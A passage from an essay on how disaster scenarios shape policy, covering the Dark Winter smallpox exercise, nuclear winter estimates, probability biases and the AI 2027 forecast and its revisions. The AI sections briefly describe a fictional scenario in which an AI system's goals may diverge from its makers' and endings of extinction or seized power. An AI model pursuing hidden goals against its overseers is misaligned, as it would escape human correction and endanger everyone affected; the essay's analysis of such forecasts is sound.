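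The script, Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), sets out three meetings of the National Security Council. The first takes place on 9 December 2002, when the council has gathered to discuss Iraqi troops near Kuwait. Doctors have confirmed 20 cases in Oklahoma City and suspect 30 more in three states. Officials offer the president three plans, each of which keeps 2.5 million doses for the armed forces:

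- Vaccinate only patients' contacts and key workers, leaving 8.9 million doses in all.
- Vaccinate everyone in the three affected cities and keep a reserve for newly affected states, leaving 6.1 million.
- Vaccinate the three cities and send a share to every state at once, leaving 1.4 million.

The players chose to vaccinate contacts and key workers. At the second meeting, on 15 December, they learned of 2,000 cases in 15 states and 300 deaths. Officials had given in to political pressure to vaccinate more widely, and 1.25 million doses remained. Two people had died in riots at a vaccination site in Philadelphia, and Texas had closed its border with Oklahoma. By 22 December there were 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 dead, 200 of them from the vaccine. The vaccine had run out, and the first new doses were at least four weeks away. A final slide showed a projection of 3 million cases and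 1 million deaths by 6 February.

Nothing the players decided could have prevented the jump from 20 cases to 2,000 that they saw at the second meeting, though it must have felt to them like a failure of their plan. In the script, all 2,000 cases came from the original attacks on about 1 December. The vaccine works only within a few days of exposure, so it was too late to protect those people by the time the council first met.

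### What a transmission rate of ten does

Barrett reports that the organisers' main assumptions were that three grams of virus, released in shopping malls in three cities, would infect 3,000 people, and that each case would infect ten others. If each case infects an average of *R* others (the transmission rate), the *n*th round of spread produces 3,000 × *R*ⁿ new cases.

| Assumed transmission rate | Infected in the attack | First round | Second round | Third round |
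|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 throughout | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 10 at first, then 2.5 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 75,000 | 187,500 |
| 3 throughout | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 2 throughout | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |

The script counts the attack victims as the first generation, so its 3 million cases appear under generation four. A rate of 10 gives a little over three times as many new cases as a rate of 3 after one round of transmission, and 37 times as many after three rounds. If the rate is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

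The difference in rates also changes the advice. In the script, each patient has about 100 contacts who need tracing. At a rate of 3, the attack and three rounds of spread produce a total of 120,000 cases. Vaccinating every contact would take 12 million doses, exactly what the country had. At a rate of 10, the same policy would need 33 million doses by the end of the second round and 333 million by the end of the third, more than one for every American. These sums are crude, because contacts overlap and vaccinating them would slow the spread. Still, an official who believed the rate was 3 could reasonably have spent money on tracing teams and isolation rooms, while one who believed it was 10 would have wanted a dose for everybody.

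### Where the ten came from

The organisers drew their rate of ten new infections per case from 34 outbreaks in Europe between 1958 and 1973, which began when travellers brought the virus back from countries where it still circulated. They estimated that only 20 per cent of Americans were still immune. During the exercise, O'Toole's briefing told the players that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others, and that low immunity, travel and city life would now help the virus spread. According to a hostile Fox News column from that autumn, the designers considered ten conservative.

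Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reviewed the same kind of evidence and reached a much lower estimate. In an appendix on smallpox transmission, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) tabulated outbreaks from the 1960s and 1970s and found that most averaged fewer than two infections per case. The high figures came from a few extraordinary patients. One man in Yugoslavia passed through three hospitals in 1972 and infected 38 people, probably a record. Another, in a hospital in Meschede, Germany, infected 17, probably through the ventilation. By contrast, Ali Maow Maalin, who in 1977 became the last person to catch smallpox naturally, had 161 known contacts, and none fell ill. Twelve of them were unvaccinated and had met him face to face.

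J. Michael Lane, who had directed the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, told Scientific American in *Uncertain Threat* that patients rarely infected more than two or three people. They became infectious only when symptoms appeared, and by then most felt too ill to leave their beds.

An average has to include the patients who infected nobody. Barrett writes that the pilgrim who brought smallpox to Yugoslavia is thought to have infected 11 people, but none of the 37 passengers on his bus and none of the 21 people in his household. The organisers say on their web page that European victims "had the potential to infect 10 to 20 others". That is true of some victims, but the range is a poor guide to the average.

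The critics' low averages are also flawed, because health workers eventually stopped every one of those outbreaks, and an outbreak that ends must average less than one new infection per case over its whole course. Many of the people exposed had also been vaccinated. For an attack, it matters more how fast the virus spreads before anyone notices it. *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, a systematic review of outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War, therefore measured only the step from the first patients to the people they infected. Across 51 outbreaks the median was 2, with a range from 0 to 38. That median may be too low for a population with little immunity. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* treated two to five infections per case as plausible for smallpox in the past.

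A rate of ten is extreme but possible for one round of spread, though keeping it there for three rounds is much harder to defend. In the Yugoslav outbreak, the pilgrim infected 11 people, who infected 140 others, or about 13 each. Those 140 infected only 23 more, or about 0.2 each, after the authorities had found the outbreak and begun vaccinating and isolating people. *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks*, a statistical study of European smallpox clusters from 1958 to 1973, estimates that control measures cut transmission by about 75 per cent. If we apply that cut to Dark Winter after the first round, the third round has 187,500 new cases, as shown in the second row of the table.

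The organisers could reply that the response had broken down in their scenario. Vaccine had run out, contacts were ignoring requests to stay at home, and 16,000 cases meant 1.6 million contacts to trace. Lane answered that a failure to isolate the sick on that scale was "totally unrealistic". We can't settle this from past outbreaks, because none began with 3,000 people infected at once.

Barrett's main complaint is that nobody showed the players the scenario's assumptions or told them about epidemics that health workers had contained quickly. Kosovo had 5 per cent of Yugoslavia's population but 71 per cent of the cases in 1972, which Barrett links to its poor clinics, roads and laboratories. Players who knew that history might have asked about clinics as well as vaccine.

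### The size of the attack

In *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, the CDC researchers Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) also estimated how much vaccine the country needed. They assumed that an attack infected 100 people and that each case infected three others. From day 30, health workers isolated a quarter of infectious patients each day, and vaccination cut transmission by a third. The model produced about 4,200 cases in a year. In past outbreaks, health workers had given a median of 2,155 doses for every case, so the country would need about 9 million doses. If each case infected only two others, it would need 3.3 million, even with the response starting fifteen days later. Allowing for bad luck and waste, the researchers judged that a stockpile of 40 million doses should be enough.

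That conclusion depends on the 100 initial infections as well as on the transmission rate. In the CDC model, total cases rise in proportion to the number of people infected at the start. If the attack infects 3,000 people, as in Dark Winter, the 4,200 cases become 126,000, which would require about 270 million doses at the same number per case. An official who used the CDC's transmission rate instead of the organisers' could therefore still want nearly one dose per American.

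Nearly all the public argument was about the transmission rate, for which there were at least records. There were no past attacks from which to estimate how many people terrorists could infect. The number of vaccine doses per case was also uncertain, ranging from 9 in a Brazilian city to more than 100,000 in Yugoslavia, where the government vaccinated 18 million people.

*Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics*, a later review of smallpox models, found that the models built after September 2001 used different assumptions and so had widely different policy implications.

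### From the exercise to the stockpile

A month after the exercise, on 23 July 2001, Nunn told a House hearing that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". By then the exercise had won attention in Congress. The CDC had contracted for 40 million doses of new vaccine before the exercise, with the first deliveries due in 2004, so the exercise did not cause that order. The script lists the contract among the facts given to the players.

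Within weeks of the attacks of 11 September, someone mailed letters containing anthrax that killed five people. Pitt Med, the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school, reports that Vice President Dick Cheney watched tapes of Dark Winter soon after 11 September and asked for a briefing. O'Toole and others gave it that month, and the magazine says the government ordered new vaccine "within the week". The magazine published this just after the university had hired O'Toole and her colleagues, and it cites no document that ties the order to the briefing. The Fox News column says only that the government had sped up the existing order for 40 million doses. Miller reported in *A Smallpox Shot in the Dark* that officials later negotiated the purchase of enough vaccine for everyone in the country, and Pitt Med says the stockpile reached 300 million doses.

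The attacks explain why the government found the money and moved quickly. Before September, it was willing to wait until 2004 for its first deliveries, and Dark Winter had not changed that. The attacks don't explain as easily why officials bought smallpox vaccine, or why they bought so much. The hijackers used no germs, and the letters contained anthrax, which antibiotics can treat and which does not spread between people. CDC researchers published their case for 40 million doses that same autumn, and the government ended up with more than seven times as many.

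Dark Winter is one possible explanation for the difference, since its scenario was about a country without enough smallpox vaccine for everyone. Another is that American officials had known for years that the Soviet Union had made smallpox weapons. A third is that Donald Henderson, who had founded O'Toole's centre at Johns Hopkins, went on to advise the health secretary and could have made the case for more vaccine without any exercise. Most likely, the attacks made new policy possible and Dark Winter influenced which policies were adopted, but the evidence for that influence comes largely from the people who ran the exercise.

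### The vaccination campaign

In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the government would begin vaccinating people against smallpox before any attack. The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* describes how the target grew. In June 2002 the government's vaccine advisers recommended vaccinating up to 20,000 people who would form response teams. In October they raised this to 500,000, multiplying about 5,100 hospitals by 100 staff each, which their chairman called a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation. The White House plan started with 500,000, went on to as many as 10 million emergency workers, and then offered the vaccine to members of the public who insisted. By the end of 2004, fewer than 40,000 people had received it.

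The Institute of Medicine concluded that the government never properly explained why it had chosen smallpox, why people needed the vaccine before an attack, or why so many of them needed it. The president repeatedly said he had no information that an attack was imminent. Senior officials, probably at the top of the executive branch, kept the CDC from speaking freely about the science. Nurses and doctors had to weigh a known risk from the vaccine against a danger that nobody would describe. Dark Winter's own briefing had put that risk at up to one serious, possibly fatal reaction in 5,000 people, or up to 2,000 reactions if 10 million people were vaccinated. Hospital managers told the Institute's committee that they had wanted evidence but received none.

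The campaign also took staff from other work. In a March 2003 survey, 79 per cent of local health agencies said smallpox work had harmed their other bioterrorism preparations. Some postponed childhood immunisations or cancelled family planning clinics.

It is doubtful how far Dark Winter was responsible for the campaign. Scientific American reported that Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had cited the exercise several times, and that the plan rested partly on mock scenarios and models. Barrett says that briefings about the exercise won support for the campaign. The Institute of Medicine gives more weight to the attacks of 2001, and notes that the country was about to go to war with Iraq, which the administration said had biological weapons. The campaign also fits the exercise's story less well than the stockpile does. The players lacked vaccine after an attack, and a bigger stockpile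 would have solved that without vaccinating anyone beforehand.

On the levels of official action, the stockpile reached implementation, while the campaign remained a formal decision that officials could not carry out. A few people in Washington could buy 300 million doses because they were worried about a frightening possibility. The campaign needed hundreds of thousands of health workers, most of whom had not been at Andrews, to each accept the same reasoning.

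### Nuclear winter and the smoke estimates

In the theory of nuclear winter, nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and burning buildings, oil and plastics give off black soot. The soot absorbs sunlight, so the air around it warms and rises while the ground below becomes dark and cold. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that rises into the stratosphere, above the rain, can stay there for years.

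To estimate the cooling, a modeller must therefore estimate which targets the warheads hit, how much there is to burn, how much of it turns to soot and how much soot rises above the rain. The modeller multiplies these four estimates, so if each is twice the true value, the amount of soot comes out sixteen times too high.

In December 1983, Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, reported in *Science* that a war of several thousand megatons could lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons could have severe effects if the warheads hit city centres, where there was most to burn. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds, seasons or geography, and they acknowledged that heat from the oceans would soften the cooling.

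Sagan quickly drew a policy from these numbers. He introduced nuclear winter to the public in *Parade* magazine three weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After*, and that winter he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that there was a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads above which a war could set off a climatic catastrophe. The superpowers together had well over 10,000 strategic warheads, and Sagan wanted them to cut their arsenals below the threshold.

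In 1986, also in *Foreign Affairs*, the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported results from a three-dimensional model with winds, oceans and seasons. The cooling was milder and shorter, closer to autumn than to winter. They thought the most apocalyptic outcomes very unlikely, but still expected a war to damage harvests in countries far from the fighting. They found no sharp threshold, so Sagan's target for arms control, which depended on one, lost its scientific basis.

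Officials in Washington had already taken the theory into account without changing policy. Congress had asked the Pentagon to report on it, and in March 1985 Caspar Weinberger accepted that nuclear winter was possible. He concluded that this possibility strengthened the case for deterrence, missile defence and the administration's existing arms proposals, much as George Shultz had argued about *The Day After*.

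The effect on Soviet policy is harder to judge. Soviet scientists ran their own climate model and publicised similar results, and Mikhail Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that the American and Russian models had been a great stimulus to act. But he was speaking long afterwards, and the treaties don't match Sagan's proposal. The START treaty of 1991 allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, far above the supposed threshold. The nuclear winter findings may have strengthened Gorbachev's wish for cuts, but they did not determine how large the cuts were.

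Scientists still disagree about the smoke from a nuclear war. In 2025 the US National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, which Congress had requested. The study follows the chain from weapons and targets through fires and soot to climate, crops and people. It finds large gaps in knowledge, including how much would burn and how much soot would reach the stratosphere. It recommends that researchers run several models on the same war scenarios and compare the results, and it does not settle on one figure for the cooling.

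### What a scenario writer can do about it

A writer must first decide whether to present a central case or a worst case. A worst case helps show what would fail. Dark Winter showed that governors and the president could issue conflicting orders and that hospitals had no spare beds, and both findings would hold even if each patient infected only three others. But a worst case is a bad basis for deciding how much to buy, because the effects of its pessimistic assumptions multiply. A writer who wants to influence a budget should present the central case, with the worst case beside it and a reason for thinking the worst case possible.

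O'Toole and her colleagues had a reason to give a single figure rather than a range. Pitt Med says they meant to shock influential people in Washington, and a million dead is more shocking than a range of outcomes. But experts will examine a shocking number sooner or later. By the autumn of 2001, newspapers and television had already reported that the CDC disagreed with this one, and a year later the government was asking health workers to trust its judgement about the same disease.

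Publishing the assumptions lets outsiders check them. In Dark Winter, the warning that the projected numbers were "highly speculative" appears in the comments accompanying the last slide. Several of the same organisers did better with Atlantic Storm, held on 14 January 2005. In that exercise, current and former officials played transatlantic leaders facing a smallpox attack. The Center for Health Security's *Atlantic Storm* lists separate papers on the method of attack, the epidemiology of smallpox and the reasoning behind the projected cases. The centre's pages for both exercises now also describe the modelling inputs as fictional. This description makes clear that nobody was predicting an attack, but it doesn't help an official decide whether ten infections per case is plausible.

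The most useful addition would be to show which values change the advice. Dark Winter could have shown the council that, with 100 contacts per case, 12 million doses would last through three rounds of spread if each case infected 3 other people, but would run out during the second round if each infected 10. The players would then have known that their first job was to find out how fast the disease was spreading, and that they had only a few weeks to do it.

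## Writing the story: detail, dates and probability

The players in Dark Winter were given a transmission rate, but they also heard about named cities, a closed state border and a riot in Philadelphia. Details like these make a disaster easier to believe, but each one also makes the whole account less likely to come true, because it is one more thing that could happen differently. A writer who wants to be both persuasive and honest has to decide how much detail to include, whether to give dates, and how to tell readers how likely the scenario is.

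### Why a longer story seems more likely

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman measured this effect in experiments published in 1983. In the best-known experiment, students read a description of Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 of them whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second answer, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

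Another of their experiments is closer to scenario writing. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high, even though two events together cannot be more likely than one of them.

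The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations that they might not have thought of themselves. The effect was smaller when the cause was obvious. Forecasters put the chance of a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 per cent on its own, and at 0.36 per cent when the scenario also included a dramatic rise in prices.

Some psychologists object that people in these experiments follow the ordinary rules of conversation. Someone who sees both statements about Linda may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this cannot explain the Istanbul result, because each group there saw only one statement. Tversky and Kahneman found that people make the mistake much less often when they think in counts, such as how many of 100 men in a health survey have had a heart attack. A scenario writer can likewise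 ask readers in how many of 100 possible futures each event happens.

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely to people, even if they don't explain how it would happen. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Asking students to explain the event as well as imagine it made no difference in either experiment.

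Carroll's subjects were students with nothing at stake, and the effect on the football predictions was inconsistent. Officials who read a scenario also hear from critics and rival advisers. Still, the experiments are a reason to distrust an official's sense that a disaster has become more likely right after an exercise about it.

Experience doesn't reliably protect people from this. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, collected experts' predictions for almost twenty years. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, describes the basic method: experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. Tetlock also had some experts work through scenarios for the futures of particular countries. As they considered more specific stories, they raised the probability of each, until their probabilities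 for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among the open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, because they could see how almost any of the stories might happen. A forecasting tournament that Tetlock later helped to run therefore taught people who used scenarios to check that their probabilities added up to 100 per cent.

### Ten likely steps

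Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each is 90 per cent likely if the one before it has happened. A reader who considers any one step will find it convincing, but the probability that all ten happen is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If each step is 80 per cent likely, that probability falls to about 11 per cent.

The disaster at the end of a story may be more likely than the story itself, because other routes could also lead to it. If twenty different stories each have a 2 per cent chance, no two of them can both happen, and all end in the same disaster, then that disaster has a 40 per cent chance. Readers may at first believe a story too readily because of its details, and then dismiss the danger as well once a critic points out how improbable those details are.

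A scenario's low probability also matters less if its purpose is to test whether a plan would work. Strope's dry dock drew its power from a much weaker plant, and that was a fault in the plan however unlikely the attack was. This defence covers only what the story shows about the plan, so a writer who relies on it can't also use the story as evidence that the war is coming.

### Writing *AI 2027*

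The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It is both a detailed story and a forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called their goal "predictive accuracy" and said they were not recommending anything.

The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and working out what would follow until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

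The story begins with unreliable AI assistants that can order a burrito. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds ever larger data centres and uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. During 2027 AI takes over all the coding, then the research, and becomes superintelligent, or far more capable than any human. OpenBrain can't tell whether its newest system, Agent-4, shares its goals, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, which the authors wrote first, OpenBrain keeps going. They added the "slowdown" ending because they also wanted to describe a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Even the more hopeful ending is grim, though. The podcast summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of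 power.

The authors knew about the conjunction problem. Eli Lifland, one of the five, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they chose what they thought most likely for the broad outline, such as the timing and whether the AI's goals would go wrong. They then filled in the details, knowing that "anything you say individually will be unlikely." For example, they had to give the AI a specific goal, and Lifland recalled thinking that the one they chose had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance.

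These improbable details made it possible to check the scenario's predictions, which could not have been done with a vaguer warning that AI might soon become dangerous. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked them in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They had expected the best AI to score 85 per cent on a test of fixing software faults by mid-2025, but it scored 74.5 per cent. They had expected the leading company to reach annualized revenue of $18 billion, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Overall, they estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the pace in the scenario.

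### The year in the title

Many readers took the title AI 2027 to mean that its authors were confident superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note to the top of the page explaining that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year. They said their medians, the dates by which they put the chance at 50 per cent, had been somewhat later.

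An event's most likely year can be earlier than the year by which it will probably have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance that an event happens before 2027, 20 per cent that it happens in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that the event has happened by the end of that year is only 30 per cent, and it doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2029. Naming the story after 2027 would be accurate, but most readers will wrongly take it to mean that the event will probably have happened by then.

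Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the best human experts at almost everything, was 2027 when the project began its first draft in January 2024, and had moved to 2028 by publication. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his and Lifland's medians for AGI up to January 2026. In later updates, the group concentrated on two earlier milestones. It defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the best human researchers without it.

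| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

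The dates moved later through 2025, then earlier through 2026. The first 2026 revision came after a few months in which AI coding had improved faster than the authors expected. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cited new models and faster growth in the length of tasks AI could complete.

### The reaction when the date moved

*AI 2027* drew its loudest reaction while the forecast dates were moving later. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that events seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that his estimate was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims that AGI is imminent, reported this under the headline *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, had noticed the change and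 was angry at having been sold "a bill of goods".

Marcus had criticised *AI 2027* from the start as "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He allowed that events might go exactly as it described, but thought it vastly more probable that they would not. He is right, and Lifland would agree. But the same is true of any detailed scenario, including ones about disasters that later happened, so the objection doesn't establish that AGI is far away.

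Marcus also overstated the revision. He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, but Kokotajlo's median was about 2030, so he still gave AGI a nearly even chance of arriving by then. Marcus also stated that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and "never was". This was a more confident forecast than any Kokotajlo had published.

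When several newspapers ran similar stories in the following weeks, the AI Futures Project complained that they had compared its old most likely year with new medians or with the output of a model. Kokotajlo's median had moved two years, from 2028 to 2030, but comparing 2030 with the old most likely year, 2027, made the change look like three. The project admitted that it had not displayed its old medians prominently, so the confusion was partly its own fault. In the comments on the project's blog, Kokotajlo told a reader that the group had published probabilities spread over several years and had said all along that it didn't know the date. The reader answered that the number 2027 had become his "claim to fame", for better or worse. Both were right, but an official who remembers one thing about a scenario will probably remember its title.

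### How fast AI has moved since

A year after the "postponement", AI progress had made it out of date. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace of AI progress from 65 to about 75 per cent of the pace in the scenario. In August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 per cent.

These percentages depend on what goes into the average. A critic in Second Thoughts noted that the 65 per cent came mainly from test scores and data-centre construction. The scenario's authors put progress on the measure most important to the story, how much AI was speeding up AI research, at only 17 per cent of what they had predicted. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

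Reality then moved ahead on the measure where it had lagged furthest. On 5 November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the results of an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR found that the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI now accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

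Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that a speed-up of that size was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of AI being able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

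Other forecasters had also misjudged the pace, in both directions. In a survey about AI in 2025 that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents expected the best score on the test of fixing software faults to reach 88 per cent by the end of the year, but it reached 81. The companies trying to build AGI, however, took in about twice as much revenue as respondents expected.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions to METR's report and found many people bringing their dates forward, although many sceptics remained. An official who stopped paying attention in November 2025 because the forecast date had moved later would have lost a year of preparation. The authors had revised their forecast in both directions as evidence came in, as forecasters should. But a revision to a later date gives busy people a reason to stop reading, and they may miss the next revision.

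### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025, after *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project published *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which sets out a test for policy proposals. The person proposing a policy tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting on their own incentives. If they can't write such a story, the policy has a serious problem.

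The group applied the test to its own work. In a draft of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had built a superhuman coder. The writers then realised that a robust agreement would need technology for each country to check on the other, and that much of it didn't exist. They added a crash programme, earlier in the story, to develop it. This also changed the group's priorities in real life, since somebody would have to start such a programme years before any treaty.

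They also applied the test to making AI companies legally liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to choose between running a system it doesn't trust and losing its lead to China, and the prospect of a lawsuit hardly matters. A supporter could answer that liability is meant for a different danger, such as criminals misusing AI. The group accepts this answer because the two sides would then be arguing about which future is more likely, which is more useful than arguing about whether liability sounds sensible.

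Failing the test is more informative than passing it. The group compares the test to requiring a builder to submit a blueprint, which exposes unworkable designs but doesn't prove that a design is the best available. A writer may also pass by making the other characters too cooperative. Having other people play those characters is one way to guard against this. The project says its tabletop exercises help because each player pursues the goals of an assigned role.

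The group acknowledges that writing a scenario can make its author more confident even while parts of the plan remain confused. It thinks the biggest risk may be anchoring, in which planners treat one imagined future as the one that will happen. Both warnings fit Carroll's and Tetlock's findings. The group's remedy is to check each policy against several futures.

### A plan for 2040

The group published its new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Axios' *First look* summarised it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", and several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and in the open. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained AI system, so that outsiders could check their safety work.

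In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work. The extra decade gives researchers time to learn how to control AI and governments time to spread the power it creates.

The date in Plan A's title has a different meaning from the one in *AI 2027*. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in notes to an interview with Kokotajlo, describe Plan A as a proposal rather than a prediction. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, calls it a wish list. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, the proposal will have failed to persuade people, but the date will not have been a wrong forecast.

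In Kingdon's terms, *AI 2027* described a problem, and Plan A adds a proposal that officials could take up in a policy window. Its authors are not optimistic about the politics. Kokotajlo told Axios it was still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen." Semafor reported early criticism from people who want AI to develop faster and reject the premise that superintelligence would destroy humanity. The November forecast leaves much less time for the plan than a reader might infer from the plan's title. If a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, governments would have to agree within months to slow down.

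### One dated path or several

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contains five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI automates its own research and advances quickly or levels off, and in whether one organisation or many control the most advanced systems. The centre consulted outside experts and had informal contact with the *AI 2027* team, but did not try to predict a single outcome. It wanted officials to test each policy against all the futures and keep the policies that work in most of them.

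A centre that writes several scenarios can still get dates wrong. In "Plateau", AI companies run short of good training data, investment dries up, and progress has slowed further by late 2026. The opposite happened, but the error does the centre little harm because it has four other scenarios. Kokotajlo's group had one timeline with two endings, so a change in the date affected everything that followed.

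The British government also uses a set of scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science, has five, built from six major uncertainties. It leaves out any new action by the British government so that officials can add a policy to each scenario and consider what changes. The office says the scenarios are not mutually exclusive and the real future will contain parts of each. This overlap is fine for testing policies, but it means nobody can give the five scenarios probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. The office also had to update an earlier set because AI had advanced.

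Officials are more likely to finish and remember a scenario that follows a single path. Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*. A single path also gives a deadline, and outsiders can later check who was right. But the writer's credibility then depends on one date, and officials who have repeated it may feel foolish when the writer revises it. Kokotajlo accepted some of this risk. He told readers that his first priority was to be correct, his second was to explain the ideas clearly to a wide audience, and reaching powerful people was "maybe third".

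A set of scenarios is safer for the writer and better for comparing policies. It also makes inaction easier to justify, because a minister who dislikes the scenarios that are expensive to prepare for can plan for the cheap one. A set without probabilities does not help governments decide how much to spend on each danger, and Tetlock's work with experts suggests that readers who supply their own probabilities will set them too high for every story. The Centre for Future Generations seems to recognise part of this problem. In *The closing window for AI governance*, it urges governments to combine scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections.

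For many decisions, an official needs an early date more than the most likely one. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for an automated coder were more than two years apart, at November 2027 and January 2030, but their dates for a 10 per cent chance were five months apart, at January and June 2027. A government that wanted safeguards ready before the chance reached 10 per cent would have had almost the same deadline from either forecast. A writer who put the 10 per cent date on the first page, next to the median, could later revise the median without seeming to withdraw the warning.

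## Showing the catastrophe to the public

An early date on the first page helps an official who is already reading. Film-makers usually aim at everyone else, hoping that a frightened public will pressure the government. For that to work, worried viewers must also want a particular policy, and enough of them must write to officials, protest, donate or vote to get the government's attention. Researchers have measured worry much more often than letters or votes, so it matters which of these a study covers.

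### What viewers of *The Day After* did

Almost everyone expected a strong reaction to *The Day After*, and dozens of research teams studied its audience. *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!' Expectations and Receptions of The Day After* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons, cleared their schedules for the next day to help distraught viewers. The director, Nicholas Meyer, said he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head." Conservatives predicted public hysteria. Supporters of a nuclear freeze, under which both superpowers would stop building nuclear weapons, organised viewing parties to recruit members.

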